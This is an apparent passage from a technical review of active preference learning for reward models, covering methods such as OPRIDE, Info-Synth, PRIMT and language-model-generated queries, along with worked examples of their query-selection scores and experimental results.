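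A method from 2026 separates the two changes better because it keeps the logged trajectories and changes the aim of the questions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that disagreement about the reward leads a program to ask about regions that don't matter for the best policy. OPRIDE trains several reward networks and uses each to learn a value function, which estimates the long-term reward from a given point. It then picks the two logged trajectories that maximise

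|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|,

where V₁ and V₂ are two of the value functions. Suppose they give trajectory A values of 10 and 6, and trajectory B values of 3 and 5. The score is |4 − (−2)| = 6. If V₁ were four points higher than V₂ for both trajectories, the score would be zero, because the two functions would agree about which trajectory is better and by how much.

Yang and colleagues report that OPRIDE outperforms earlier offline methods and performs well with as few as ten queries on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. This supports the view that the relevance of queries matters and that a program can choose relevant ones without simulating anything. But OPRIDE also gives less weight to future rewards where the value functions disagree when it trains the policy, so better queries may not explain all of the improvement. A result from ten answers also means little unless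 a constant reward does much worse on the same recordings. OPRIDE is a fairer comparison than OPRL for judging what simulation adds to Sim-OPRL, because OPRIDE and Sim-OPRL both choose queries that help find the best policy.

### When the rollouts are harder to judge

Pace and colleagues generated all the labels in their experiments from each task's true reward function. Their theory applies the Bradley–Terry model to every pair and has no term for a labeller who finds rollouts harder to judge.

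A rough calculation shows how much difficulty would cancel out the savings. Suppose a labeller understands every recorded trajectory but has to guess in a share q of the comparisons between rollouts. For close comparisons, this multiplies the number of answers needed by about

1 / (1 − q)².

Sim-OPRL would lose its advantage over uncertain logged pairs if the labeller guessed in about 12% of comparisons in FourRooms, 14% in Gridworld, 16% in HalfCheetah or 41% in the sepsis simulation.

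Skipping unclear pairs does less damage than guessing, because a skipped pair takes time but adds no error. The advantage would then disappear if labellers skipped 23% to 30% of pairs in the same three tasks, or 65% in the sepsis simulation. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' test with imagined driving, at least one of the two labellers skipped 35% of the pairs. Video is easier to garble than a position on a grid, but the modest savings in the three middle tasks could still disappear with human labellers.

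A doctor may approve a treatment because a simulated rollout shows a recovery that wouldn't happen, just as a convincing but wrong video can mislead a viewer. A logged trajectory shows what happened to the patient. Pessimism reduces the risk from simulation where the five dynamics models disagree, but not where they all make the same mistake.

### Real patients and synthetic ones

Pace and colleagues give patient privacy as another reason to use rollouts in medicine. OPRL requires showing experts the records of real patients, while Sim-OPRL can use synthetic ones. Where a hospital strictly controls access to its data, outside doctors could therefore answer questions without seeing anyone's records.

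However, whoever trains the dynamics model still needs the real data. Synthetic trajectories aren't necessarily anonymous either, because a model can reproduce unusual cases from its training data almost exactly. Pace and colleagues did not measure how closely the rollouts resembled individual records, and their patients were themselves simulated. A hospital would need to test for such copies or train the model with a method that limits any one patient's influence. Such a method usually makes a model less accurate, which would increase the dynamics error and the number of questions for the doctors.

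Synthetic patients also lack details that the model leaves out, such as allergies or the reason for a change of drug. A doctor comparing two real treatments could look these up, but has to judge a synthetic patient's treatment from the few measurements that the model predicts.

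## Synthesised queries and pool selection in controller tuning and text summaries

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) describes Info-Synth, a method that calculates which two items would make the most informative comparison. The paper studies both robot controllers and text summaries. A robot can try any controller settings the method produces, so the ideal pair can be compared directly. Text summaries can be represented as lists of numbers, but there may be no written summaries that match the two lists the method calculates. When only existing items can be compared, Info-Synth searches for the real pair that best matches the ideal one.

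### A preference as a point

Info-Synth uses an ideal-point model, in which the person and the items are points in the same space and the person prefers the nearer item. This suits features such as the amount of detail in a summary, where there can be too little or too much, whereas under a linear reward more of a good feature is always better. Learning the preference means locating the person's point, w.

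The usual response model for two items p and q applies the logistic function to

k (‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²),

where ‖w − q‖ is the distance from w to q and k sets how reliable the answers are. With a constant k, questions about items that are far apart get more reliable answers, so a program that maximises information gain tends towards extreme pairs, as in the driving example.

Nadagouda and colleagues assume that people also struggle when both items are far from what they want. In their model, the noise in a person's impression of an item grows with the square of its distance from w. The probability of choosing p is the logistic function, or a similar S-shaped function, of

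(‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²) / (σ₀ √(‖w − q‖⁴ + ‖w − p‖⁴)),

where σ₀ sets the overall noise.

Suppose a passenger's ideal speed is 51 km/h and σ₀ is 0.3. Offered 49 or 51 km/h, the passenger picks the better speed 97% of the time. The rate falls to 71% for 49.9 and 50.1 km/h, which are nearly the same, and for 40 and 60 km/h, which are both far from the ideal.

The model handles near-identical items less well than this suggests, because its predictions depend only on the ratio of the two distances. If one option is exactly 51 km/h and the other is 51.001, the predicted accuracy is still 97%, though no passenger could feel the difference. The model does not include a smallest perceptible difference, unlike the "About Equal" model that Bıyık and colleagues used.

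Nadagouda and colleagues illustrate their assumption about dissimilar items but do not test it on people. Some older evidence counts against this assumption. In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) fitted three noise models to 958,479 crowdsourced judgements about which of two foods is more like a third. The model that made answers about distant pairs less reliable was not the best fit in any of the dimensions they reported for Gaussian noise. However, its formula differs from the one in Info-Synth, and the judgements were about similarity rather than preference.

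### Calculating the ideal pair

Info-Synth approximates the posterior over w by a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes the uncertainty about w in each direction. It then builds the pair in three steps, using the two terms of information gain.

1. **Midpoint.** The first term is highest when both answers are equally likely. Centring the pair on μ ensures this, because every possible position of w then has an equally likely mirror image on the other side, where the person would give the opposite answer.
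2. **Direction.** The second term, the labeller's own uncertainty, should be as low as possible. The pair therefore lies along v₁, the direction in which the posterior is most spread out, so that w is likely to be clearly closer to one item than to the other.
3. **Separation.** The program tries different values of r, half the distance between the items, and keeps the one with the lowest expected uncertainty in the answer.

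The resulting pair is

p = μ + r v₁ and q = μ − r v₁.

A rough calculation gives a value of r close to the square root of the sum of the variances, and the program starts its search there. Under the response model, answers would be unreliable if the items were too close together or too far apart.

This derivation does not guarantee the best pair, because it fixes the midpoint using only the first term. A pair centred slightly elsewhere could lose a little on the first term and gain more on the second.

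Suppose the two coordinates of a summary are its detail and its formality. The program's best guess is that a reader's ideal summary lies at (0.4, 0.2), with variances of 0.09 for detail and 0.01 for formality and no correlation between them. The standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.1, so the program is least certain about detail, and v₁ is (1, 0). With an illustrative r of 0.3, the pair is

(0.4 + 0.3, 0.2) = (0.7, 0.2) and (0.4 − 0.3, 0.2) = (0.1, 0.2).

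The reader would compare a detailed summary with a brief one of equal formality. As the posterior narrows, the items move closer together. If both standard deviations fell to a tenth of their current values, r would be about 0.03, and the reader might no longer notice the difference between the summaries.

### When the nearest items ask a different question

If nobody has written those two summaries, the simplest remedy is to replace each synthetic point with the nearest existing item. *Active learning via query synthesis and nearest neighbour search* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2015) does this for a classifier. According to Schumann and Rehbein's *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification* (2019), the method locates the classifier's boundary by a procedure like binary search, then shows the annotator the unlabelled example nearest to the synthetic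 point, so the annotator never sees anything like the blurred digits of 1992.

With a pair, both replacements can be close and still change the question. Suppose only four summaries exist:

| Summary | Detail, formality | Distance from (0.7, 0.2) | Distance from (0.1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| B | (0.35, −0.05) | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| C | (1.1, 0.2) | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| D | (−0.3, 0.2) | 1.00 | 0.40 |

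The nearest items are A and B. Their midpoint is still (0.4, 0.2), but they differ by only 0.1 in detail and by 0.5 in formality, so the direction of the pair has turned by 79 degrees. The reader would now mostly be judging formality, where the program's estimate is already fairly certain. C and D are each slightly further from the synthesised points, but they differ only in level of detail.

With σ₀ = 0.3, a rough numerical calculation gives an information gain of 0.6 bits for the synthesised pair, 0.3 for A and B, and 0.45 for C and D. Matching the items separately would therefore keep about half the information, while C and D would keep three quarters.

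### Matching the whole pair

Info-Synth has two methods for choosing both items in a pair together. Each method first filters the available pairs using a score that takes little compute, then calculates the information gain of the remaining pairs and uses the one with the highest gain as the query.

The first, Pair M-dist, estimates how much information is lost by moving away from the synthesised pair. Near a maximum the slope is zero, so the loss depends mainly on the curvature. If Δz lists the changes in all the coordinates of both items, the loss is about

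½ Δzᵀ M Δz,

where the matrix M describes how sharply information gain falls in each direction. For example, a shift of 0.1 costs 0.04 bits in a direction with curvature 8, but only 0.01 bits where the curvature is 2. The score is a Mahalanobis distance, which counts some directions more heavily than others. But M has a row and a column for every coordinate of both items, so it becomes expensive to calculate when items have many coordinates. The approximation is also less reliable for pairs far from the synthesised one.

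The second method, Pair Opt-dist, avoids the matrix by penalising a pair for departing from the ideal midpoint and from the ideal difference between items:

Σᵢ (bᵢ − μᵢ)² / Σᵢᵢ + λ ‖(p − q) − 2r v₁‖².

Here b is the pair's midpoint and Σᵢᵢ is the variance of coordinate i. Nadagouda and colleagues set λ to 0.1 times the number of coordinates divided by the total variance, so the filter restricts the midpoint tightly and the rest loosely.

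In the example, λ is 0.1 × 2 / 0.1 = 2, and the midpoint penalty is zero for both A–B and C–D. The differences between items are (0.1, 0.5) for A–B and (1.4, 0) for C–D, compared with an ideal of (0.6, 0), so the scores are 1.0 and 1.28. The filter therefore slightly favours A–B, which differs mainly in the wrong feature. Keeping only the best 20% of the six possible pairs would leave just A–B and discard C–D, the more informative pair. Keeping 60% would retain C–D, which would then be selected for its higher information gain. Both percentages were tested on the Reddit summaries.

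### The cost of scoring every pair

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. A pool of 500 items contains 124,750 pairs, and one of 10,000 contains about 50 million. Scoring a pair by information gain takes roughly S × d operations, where S is the number of posterior samples and d is the number of coordinates. With 1,000 samples and ten coordinates, scoring every pair in a pool of 500 items takes about 1.2 billion operations per question. Info-Synth takes on the order of S × d² operations, or 100,000, to calculate the ideal pair, plus the search for r.

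Programs often score only part of a large pool. Canal and colleagues built a pool of 10,000 foods but scored at most one pair in a thousand in their supplementary experiments. They also proposed a score that favours pairs whose dividing boundary passes near the posterior mean and cuts across the direction of greatest uncertainty. This score takes less computation because it needs the mean and covariance only once per question, instead of a pass through all the samples for each pair. With simulated users, it located the preference about as accurately as information gain did. Info-Synth uses much the same midpoint and direction, and adds a rule for how far apart the items should be.

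*Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features* (Chumbalov, Maystre and Grossglauser, 2019) describes GaussSearch, a method that saves computation but asks more questions. It helps someone find a particular item by repeatedly asking which of two others resembles it more. To choose each pair, it draws one point from the posterior, reflects it across the best dividing boundary, and shows the real items nearest to the two points. With a simulated user who answered about 10% of questions wrongly, exhaustively searching for the pair with the highest information gain took an average of 4.9 questions to find the target among 50 items and 6.5 among 100. GaussSearch needed about two more in each case but ran several orders of magnitude faster. Beyond 100 items, the exhaustive search took more than a minute per question.

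Chumbalov and colleagues also tested their approach on five people who searched 513 photographs for a given actor. At each step, the participants clicked on whichever of four faces looked most like the target. Once the system had learned a map of the faces from about 10,000 earlier comparisons, a search took around two minutes, at about five seconds per answer. That works out to about 24 screens, compared with an expected 64 if the faces were shown at random. People can evidently answer questions built from the nearest real items, though recognising a known face is easier than stating a preference.

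### Synthetic items and simulated answers

Nadagouda and colleagues first tested Info-Synth on random points in four and ten dimensions. They drew the items from a cube with coordinates between −4 and 4 and the simulated user's ideal point from the smaller cube between −1 and 1. They ran five trials of each method, with 100 questions per trial.

In four dimensions, Info-Synth located the ideal point more accurately than random synthesised pairs. It was about as accurate as GaussSearch at a noise level of 0.001 and clearly more accurate at 0.1. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with GaussSearch is imperfect because GaussSearch was not designed for their response model.

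Info-Synth also beat an exhaustive search of the pairs formed by 500 real items, probably because the pool is too sparse. With 500 items in a four-dimensional cube of this size, neighbours are about 1.7 units apart, so a program that has located the ideal point to within a few tenths of a unit can rarely find a suitably close pair. Synthesis can always produce one, but a person might not be able to tell the items apart.

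When the program could ask only about real items, synthesis lost this advantage. In ten dimensions, Pair M-dist was as accurate as exhaustive search, but faster. A simpler method tried combinations of several near neighbours of each synthesised point. It matched both methods when there were 500 items, but with only 100 it eventually stopped improving, even though it had about as much computation as Pair M-dist.

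### Reddit summaries with recorded answers

The second experiment used a public data set of Reddit posts, in which people had chosen the better of two summaries of the same post. A small language model turned each post and summary into a list of 512 numbers, which the researchers reduced to 128. The program then estimated one person's ideal point in the resulting 128-dimensional space and predicted which summaries the person would prefer.

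The answers came from people and had all been recorded beforehand. The main test used one person who had judged 1,874 pairs, and the appendix adds two others who had judged 1,010 and 837. The program could only choose which recorded answers to use next, and no reader saw a synthesised summary.

Nadagouda and colleagues plot accuracy and selection time rather than tabulating them. Pair Opt-dist was about as accurate as exhaustive search and selected each question much faster. Keeping 20% of the pairs after filtering was faster than keeping 60%, but required somewhat more answers to reach the same accuracy.

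With 1,000 posterior samples, scoring all 1,874 pairs takes roughly 240 million operations. Calculating the ideal pair takes about 16 million, filtering takes less than one million, and scoring the best 20% takes about 48 million, for a total of about 65 million. Scoring the best 60% instead raises the total to about 160 million. These counts exclude sampling the posterior, which both methods have to do.

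Matching therefore reduced computation but not labelling. Someone still has to read two summaries for each selected pair, and the stricter filter slightly increases the number of summaries they have to read. Faster selection helps the labeller only if they would otherwise have to wait for the next question.

### Tuning a simulated robot

In the third experiment, the program could use its synthesised queries directly. A simulated wheeled robot had to follow a curved path. Three numbers, called gains, set how strongly it corrected its position along the path, its sideways error and its heading. Each query compared two sets of gains by running the robot with both. The program searched over the logarithms of the gains because suitable values can differ by several orders of magnitude.

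Any two sets of gains produce motion that obeys the simulator's equations, but extreme gains could still make the robot swerve in ways no engineer would choose.

The robot drove four kinds of path, including a hairpin and a figure of eight. It started in the correct position, one unit to the side or turned 45 degrees away. Info-Synth had the lowest tracking error in all the reported comparisons, without having to score each candidate in a pool. Exhaustive selection from a sampled pool of gains matched it in some comparisons and was consistently better than random synthesised gains.

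According to the appendix, an automated oracle answered the queries instead of an engineer. It measured how far each run strayed from the path and was more likely to pick the run with the smaller error. It chose almost at random when the errors were similar and nearly always answered correctly when one run was much better. Because it had no difficulty with very dissimilar runs, the experiment does not test the assumption that sets Info-Synth's response model apart, but it does show that the method can work when answers follow a different model.

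The oracle also averaged the errors over several paths or starting positions before each answer. An engineer would have to watch several runs with each set of gains to make the same comparison, and might care about jerky steering as well as distance from the path.

### New runs from unfamiliar starting states

Info-Synth chooses both items in a query to be informative together. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler form of synthesis to learn the objective function for model predictive control, the planning method that ReQueST's agents use. The objective gives each trajectory a cost, which serves as a negative reward in the Bradley–Terry model.

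For each query, the program chooses the starting state furthest from every starting state it has already used. It produces one trajectory with the latest learned controller and another with a controller picked at random from a collection of earlier ones. Both trajectories are closed-loop runs, which show what the system does as the controller keeps responding to it, not just what the controller planned. After receiving the answer, the program retrains the objective and adds the resulting controller to the collection.

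The two runs start from the same state, as in the 2017 driving queries. Otherwise, a run that starts at rest in the target position would beat even an excellent recovery from a difficult start.

This strategy explores new starting states but doesn't search for a comparison whose outcome is uncertain. El Hasnaouy and colleagues warn that it lacks an exploration term and can get stuck on one solution.

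Their pool-based strategy selects from existing pairs by multiplying each pair's uncertainty by its total distance. Uncertainty is highest when the predicted answer is 50:50. Total distance is the pair's distance from the nearest labelled pair plus the distance between its own two trajectories. Including the distance between the two trajectories offsets the bias of uncertainty towards near-identical ones. For example, a pair of near-identical trajectories with the maximum uncertainty of 0.5 and a total distance of 0.1 scores 0.05. A pair with a predicted answer of 70:30 has an uncertainty of 0.3, so with a total distance of 2 it scores 0.6.

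### Forty answers against three hundred

The test system consisted of three masses connected by springs, which the controller had to bring to rest by pushing the outer two. A formula replaced the human and selected the run that settled sooner or, if both took equally long, the one with the smaller peak force.

Both strategies began with 20 labelled pairs and added 20 more. The researchers compared the resulting controllers with one trained on all 300 pairs (the initial 20 and the 280 in the pool). The table shows how many time steps each controller took to settle from 200 new starting states.

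| Controller | Labelled pairs | Average settling time | Longest settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the whole pool | 300 | 8.86 | 17 |
| Pool-based selection | 40 | 8.48 | 13 |
| Query synthesis | 40 | 9.55 | 19 |

Both controllers also did better than one trained on 40 pairs, 20 of them randomly selected. By the formula, the pool-based controller beat the 300-pair controller from 101 of the 200 starting states, and the synthesis controller beat it from 98. But the synthesis controller settled sooner in only 37 of its wins. In the other 61, it settled at the same time and used less force. The pool-based controller settled sooner in 66 of its wins, so it did better on the main criterion with the same number of answers.

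In every round, El Hasnaouy and colleagues also used the formula to choose between two versions of the objective, trained from different starting points. They kept the version with the shorter worst-case settling time on ten test runs. They note that in practice a person would have to compare the two resulting controllers each round. Over 20 rounds, this would add at least 20 comparisons, as many as the active learning itself required.

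## Queries written by language models

Info-Synth could calculate where an ideal pair of summaries would lie but couldn't write them. A language model can write a new example in seconds, and it can also generate direct questions about a preference. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared such queries with examples from a pool and with descriptions that people wrote unaided. People answered the queries in the main experiments.

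### Five minutes with GPT-4

GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, had to learn one person's preferences in one of three domains: which online articles the person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings look like valid email addresses. It read the conversation so far and wrote the next query in one of three forms:

- an invented example to judge, such as the title and description of an article about yoga and mental health
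- a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health
- an open-ended question, such as which hobbies the person has and why.

The researchers simply instructed the model to write the most informative query. They did not calculate an acquisition function.

For the articles, one comparison group labelled random stories from a collection of 160,000 news stories, and another labelled stories that a program picked in turn from 15 clusters of similar ones. The other two domains had no ready pool of items to label. In all three domains, a further group wrote a paragraph about their preferences.

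The study involved 388 people, with 19 to 31 for each method in each domain, and each person had five minutes to interact. They then answered yes or no to a set of test cases, and GPT-4 predicted those answers from what they had written. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. Li and colleagues measured how far this score rose above its level before any interaction, minute by minute, and took the area under the curve. This gives a higher result to methods that learn early. A method that gains 0.10 in the first minute and then stops has an area of 0.45, while one that climbs steadily to 0.10 over five minutes has an area of 0.25.

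All three kinds of generated query improved the predictions in every domain, though for emails the improvement was significant only with the invented examples. Yes-or-no questions beat the written paragraphs in all three domains, but the difference was not significant in the bread domain.

Only the article domain allows a comparison with a pool. The generated queries did significantly better there than labels on pool items, and the open-ended questions did best. An open-ended question differs from a pool item in format as well as origin, so this result is weak evidence on whether an invented article is a better query than a real one. The pool method also selected items for variety rather than information gain. This probably mattered less, since selecting at random, for variety or for uncertainty worked about equally well in the researchers' simulations.

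### Effort, and what people leave out

Participants rated how mentally demanding the task was on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found interacting with the program less demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to label examples or answer yes or no. The paper plots the averages without listing them. According to the abstract, generated queries take less effort than writing prompts or labelling examples, but the results section describes them only as equally or less demanding. Labelling was among the easier formats whether the examples were real or invented, so the ease may come from the format.

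People who wrote paragraphs overestimated how much they had covered. After seeing the test cases, they lowered their average rating of their own coverage from 5.3 out of 7 to 3.9 for articles, and from 5.4 to 4.8 for the bread. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

### From single texts to pairs of trajectories

These queries are texts about single cases, not pairs of trajectories. An article doesn't have to obey the laws of motion, and people can judge its title without watching anything. The study therefore can't show whether people could compare robot movements generated by a language model.

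Some of this approach carries over to real trajectories. A general question such as "Do you mind passing close to other cars?" applies to every driving clip, while a comparison concerns only two. The email example shows why the program should then check the answer against concrete clips. Free comments also help because they can record distinctions that a plain yes would hide. Asked about stealing from a large corporation to feed a family, one participant had no problem with it but objected to stealing to get back at the company.

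Measuring results per minute would also be useful for trajectories, because it accounts for viewing time and slow answers, which the number of queries leaves out.

### Calculating which question to ask

Later work mostly replaces the instruction to "be informative" with an explicit score. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) has the language model list possible answers to the underlying problem and discard those that contradict what the user has said. The model then synthesizes a small pool of new candidate questions, and the program selects the one with the highest information gain to ask the user.

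They tested it on the game 20 Questions, with a second language model simulating the user. The table shows how often GPT-4o, a model from 2024, identified the target, with 100 targets in each category.

| How the program chose the question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes one question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model picks from the candidates | 70% | 50% | 42% |
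| Most uncertain answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The top row is close to what Li and colleagues did. Even when given good candidate queries, the model was much worse at picking the most informative one than a calculation based on its own predictions.

The gap between the bottom two rows comes from the noise term in information gain. This term lowers the score of questions that would be hard to answer even for someone who knew who the mystery celebrity was, such as whether the celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal. In a film recommendation task with 200 simulated users, choosing the question with the most uncertain answer was no better than letting the model write one question, but choosing by information gain did help.

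*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that success rates often approached 100% when the user volunteered preferences, but were far lower when the user only answered questions. Most of the models could use the information but failed to ask for it. *GUIDE* (2026) instead addresses the models' inferences, which can be inconsistent or focus too much on irrelevant details. It uses the language model as an interface and estimates preferences with a separate structured process. Its tests used investor profiles with known preferences.

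Simulated users are a weak substitute for people here. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play invented personas, the methods generally ranked as they had with human participants on the article and email tasks, but not on the moral question about stealing bread. *TO-GATE* (2025), which uses conversations generated by GPT-4 to train models to ask better questions, acknowledges that real conversations could differ.

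### Trajectories from generated code

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to produce trajectories for robots. It builds on PEBBLE and addresses the same problem, which is that early clips all look equally bad.

Before training, GPT-4o divides the task described in its prompt into three to five phases, such as approaching a door handle and gripping it, and writes Python code for each phase. Running the code with different starting positions and settings, such as the height of the approach, yields 200 trajectories for PEBBLE's replay buffer.

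Some of the language model's trajectories complete the task. Others fail in a sensible way, for instance by reaching for a button and missing it. PRIMT treats them all as candidates for comparison, not as examples of good behaviour. A labeller can choose between a near miss and random movement, and the ensemble also tends to disagree strongly about such pairs, so the program selects them often.

GPT-4o also supplies the labels. It judges each pair from the recorded numbers and, separately, from a selection of still frames. It repeats each kind of judgement several times with the order shuffled, and a set of weighted rules combines the verdicts. People labelled only 200 pairs, all from one task, which the researchers used to study when each kind of judgement is reliable. The "human" feedback in the paper's comparison comes from a simulated user that reads the benchmark's true reward. Wang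 and colleagues estimate that 20,000 human answers would cost $1,000 to $2,000 per task, compared with roughly $80 to $124 for the models.

### Editing a trajectory to make it worse

During training, whenever one trajectory clearly wins a comparison, GPT-4o identifies the steps that made it better. It then changes one of them, for example by delaying the grip, and lightly smooths the two or three steps on either side, leaving the rest unchanged. The program discards large edits and keeps an edited version only if GPT-4o judges from the numbers that it is worse than the original.

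The pair is meant to show the reward model which moment mattered. An extra training loss reinforces this. If r is the reward for a step in the original and r′ the reward for the same step in the edited version, the loss adds

log(1 + exp(r′ − r)) at edited steps and (r − r′)² at all others.

The first term is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 0.13 when the original's reward is higher by 2. If an edit changed exactly one step, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would have the same effect, because only that step could make the total rewards differ. The extra loss can change what the reward model learns only when several steps differ, as they do after smoothing.

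Wang and colleagues removed each component in turn in two tasks, opening a door and picking up an object, with five runs each. Without the generated starting trajectories, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final performance, and the labels included more undecided verdicts. However, PEBBLE trains the agent from the same buffer that supplies the queries, so the generated trajectories may have sped up early learning partly by improving the training data rather than the queries.

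Removing the edited trajectories lowered final performance significantly, and so did keeping them without the extra loss. The table shows how well the learned reward matched the true one in five tasks. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than predicting the average reward everywhere.

| Task | Full method | Edited trajectories, no extra loss | No edited trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
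| Pressing a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Picking up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Stacking a cube | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
| Opening a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Adding the synthetic, edited trajectories without the extra loss did not reliably help, and in two of the five tasks it gave a worse match than leaving them out.

### Plausible text and possible motion

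A language model learns which words and lines of code tend to follow others. Its invented articles therefore read like real ones, but that doesn't ensure that anyone would publish them. Similarly, code for a robot's movement can have orderly approach, grip and release steps and run without errors, yet describe a door that opens before the gripper touches it.

PRIMT's prompt for the door task requires 100 steps, smooth transitions, no collisions with the table, and actions that agree with the changes in state. A physics simulator would enforce that agreement, but here it is an instruction to the model that writes the code. The example input gives the object's starting orientation as four zeros, which is not a valid rotation in the format the prompt specifies, though it may be only a placeholder.

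The edited versions are riskier. If an edit makes the gripper close three steps late but leaves the rest of the recording unchanged, the cube may rise before the gripper is holding it. Such a trajectory stays within the limit on edit size because it is close to a real one. Wang and colleagues do not describe replaying the edited actions in the simulator, which would reveal the problem. The remaining check has a known weakness. In their examples, GPT-4o, working from the numbers, missed that a gripper had caught the hinge side of a door and judged a failed attempt to be as successful as a completed one.

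The finished policies also ran on a real robot arm, where they lifted a block in seven of ten trials and stacked a block in six. An earlier method lifted a block in four and stacked one in two. These results show that the learned behaviour can work outside the simulator, but not that the queries behind it were realistic.

Li and colleagues tested their text predictions on real newspaper and magazine articles, so preferences learned from invented articles had to apply to published ones. Their email and bread test cases were written by hand. Unusual cases are less of a problem for email, since an email checker has to handle whatever people type.

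### Prompts from a pool, responses from the model

Reward learning for language models usually combines both sources. The prompts come from an existing collection, and the model generates the responses that the labeller compares. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) adds active selection to this arrangement. In each round, the program:

1. draws a batch of prompts from the pool
2. has the current model write several responses to each
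3. selects some of the possible pairs, either at random or actively
4. sends those pairs to a judge model, which stands in for human labellers
5. trains the language model directly on the preferred responses.

The active version first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. This method had trouble improving on randomly chosen pairs.

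The responses come from the current model, like the recent rollouts that QPA uses, so they are relevant to what the model does now. The prompts are only as relevant as the pool they are drawn from, and may not resemble what future users will ask.

Choosing the largest predicted difference also fits poorly with the aim of gaining information. If the predicted difference is 4, the answer is almost certain under the program's own estimate and can provide at most 0.13 bits. The label is most useful if that estimate is wrong. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead recommends pairs with nearly equal rewards, on the grounds that they are the most ambiguous. With human labellers, these pairs would have the same drawback as the near-ties that volume removal favours.
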